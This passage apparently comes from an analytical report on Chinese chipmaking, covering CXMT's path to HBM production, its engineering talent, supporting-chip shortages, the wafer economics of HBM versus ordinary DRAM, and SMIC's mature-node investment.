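Skilled people seem to matter more than size. CXMT built its first products on patents and documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Wang and colleagues argue that engineers who had worked abroad then turned this knowledge into a working process and let CXMT move on to newer DRAM and HBM. One of them, Karl-Heinz Kuesters, had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors. Engineers like him would have had little reason to join a company without a DRAM factory.

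CXMT's chief executive, Cao Kanyu, told investors in November that the company's process had matured and yields had improved, Zhang reports. Such improvements help with the memory cells in an HBM die, but not with vias, thinning and stacking. Making another 50,000 wafers a month of ordinary DRAM would give CXMT's engineers little practice in those steps, which they have yet to master.

Growth in DRAM capacity could also help by giving CXMT room to make HBM without cutting supplies to other customers. According to Epoch AI, analysts expect the company to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030 and raise HBM's share of it from 9% to more than 30%. Together, these changes would increase its HBM wafer output about tenfold, compared with threefold if HBM's share stayed the same.

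The Chinese government is pressing CXMT to share DRAM technology with three other memory makers, XMC, JHICC and Swaysure, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*. That could create more HBM suppliers later, but CXMT's experienced engineers would have to spend time teaching other companies while its own HBM yields are still low.

### Have supporting chips ever been the limit?

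A shortage of cheap chips can stop the production of expensive goods. In 2021, carmakers around the world halted assembly lines because they lacked microcontrollers and power chips. Data centre equipment has had similar problems. In 2022, the American company Cisco could not deliver some network equipment because lockdowns in Shanghai had interrupted its supply of power components.

There seems to be no documented case of a shortage of supporting chips stopping accelerator production. Analysts cited by Zhang in November 2026 named HBM, advanced packaging and manufacturing capacity as the limits on Chinese AI chips, not power or control chips. Companies also have more ways to avoid a shortage of supporting chips, because many foreign suppliers make them and export controls rarely cover them.

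Accelerators need few supporting chips relative to China's total chip output. Even if each accelerator, with its share of the server and network, needed 1,000 supporting chips, a generous assumption, Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators would need 1.5 billion, or 0.25% of China's output in 2026.

A particular type of chip could still run short. SMIC already cannot meet demand for power chips, specialty memory and controllers. Ma reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, cited an industry view that a severe capacity shortage in 2027 will last until the middle or second half of 2028. Additional mature-node capacity would help prevent such a shortage from delaying servers, but it would not provide more logic dies or HBM.

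AI servers also need more ordinary processors and memory than before. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that server designs are moving from one central processor per four accelerators towards one per accelerator. Kim Yang-paeng of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade thinks Chinese firms without access to the best American accelerators will mainly need more ordinary DDR5 for their servers, according to The Investor's *Chinese chipmaker directs $4.4 billion toward conventional memory*. Some of CXMT's ordinary DRAM therefore goes into the same data centres as Huawei's accelerators.

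### Competition for wafers, money and engineers

The memory boom also gives CXMT a strong reason not to make HBM. TechInsights found that HBM sells for nearly the same price per bit as ordinary DRAM but costs about three times as much to make. The Investor reports that CXMT therefore earns more from ordinary DRAM.

The average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.90 per gigabit, or $15.20 per gigabyte, according to 박. At 1,750 gigabytes per wafer, a wafer of ordinary DRAM would bring in about $26,600. The price at which an HBM wafer earns the same is

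HBM price = $26,600 ÷ gigabytes in working HBM stacks per wafer

The next table uses the earlier estimate of 528 HBM dies per wafer, each with 3 gigabytes, and ignores the cost of stacking.

| Overall HBM yield | Gigabytes per wafer | HBM price needed per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 400 | $67 |
| 40% | 630 | $42 |
| 70% | 1,110 | $24 |

At a 25% yield, CXMT would need more than four times the average DRAM price for its HBM. Accelerator makers might be willing to pay that. The 96 gigabytes in a 950DT would cost about $5,000 more than at the average price. This increase is a quarter of the accelerator's assumed price of $20,000, which is within the range of September's price rises. Better yields would make HBM much more attractive to CXMT even if nobody paid more for it.

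Forecasts of CXMT's HBM production have varied widely. A South Korean report described by Wccftech forecast that the company would devote about 60,000 wafers, a fifth of its production, to HBM3. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues expected only about 30,000 a month by the end of the year. Profits from ordinary DRAM and CXMT's technical problems with HBM3 may each explain part of the difference.

Long contracts could make it harder for CXMT to switch wafers to other products later. CXMT has reportedly sold its output through the end of 2027, and ByteDance alone signed a five-year contract for more than $7 billion of server memory. But at the average DRAM price, that contract would take only about 4,400 wafers a month, so it would do little to stop CXMT from changing its plans.

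Wang and colleagues expect the government to push CXMT towards HBM even where ordinary DRAM pays better, and they include this pressure in their forecast of 100,000 HBM wafers a month in 2028. State ownership makes such pressure easier to apply, and state investment vehicles together held over 30% of the company when it listed.

Mature logic also competes with advanced production for money and machines. The $8.87 billion that SMIC planned to spend on capacity for 100,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and above would pay for about 15,000 a month of advanced capacity, at the cost per wafer of capacity of TSMC's Arizona fab. That equals the increase in advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2026. But SMIC could not simply have built advanced capacity instead, because export controls restrict many of the machines it would need. Mature fabs can also import machines that an advanced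 fab could not, which can help advanced production if the owners can later move those machines to advanced fabs.

There is less evidence on competition for engineers. CXMT has recruited heavily from South Korea and Taiwan, and Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. This suggests that experienced memory engineers are scarce in China, so new DRAM lines and HBM probably compete for some of the same people. There seem to be no figures on how much this competition has delayed HBM.

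Whether ordinary chips help pay for advanced ones also matters for American policy. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* describes interest in Chinese memory from the Pentagon, Apple and gamers, as the three leading makers devote more capacity to HBM. In the current shortage, American orders would add little to what CXMT can invest, because it already sells everything it makes at high prices. They would matter more in a downturn, when foreign customers could help it keep investing.
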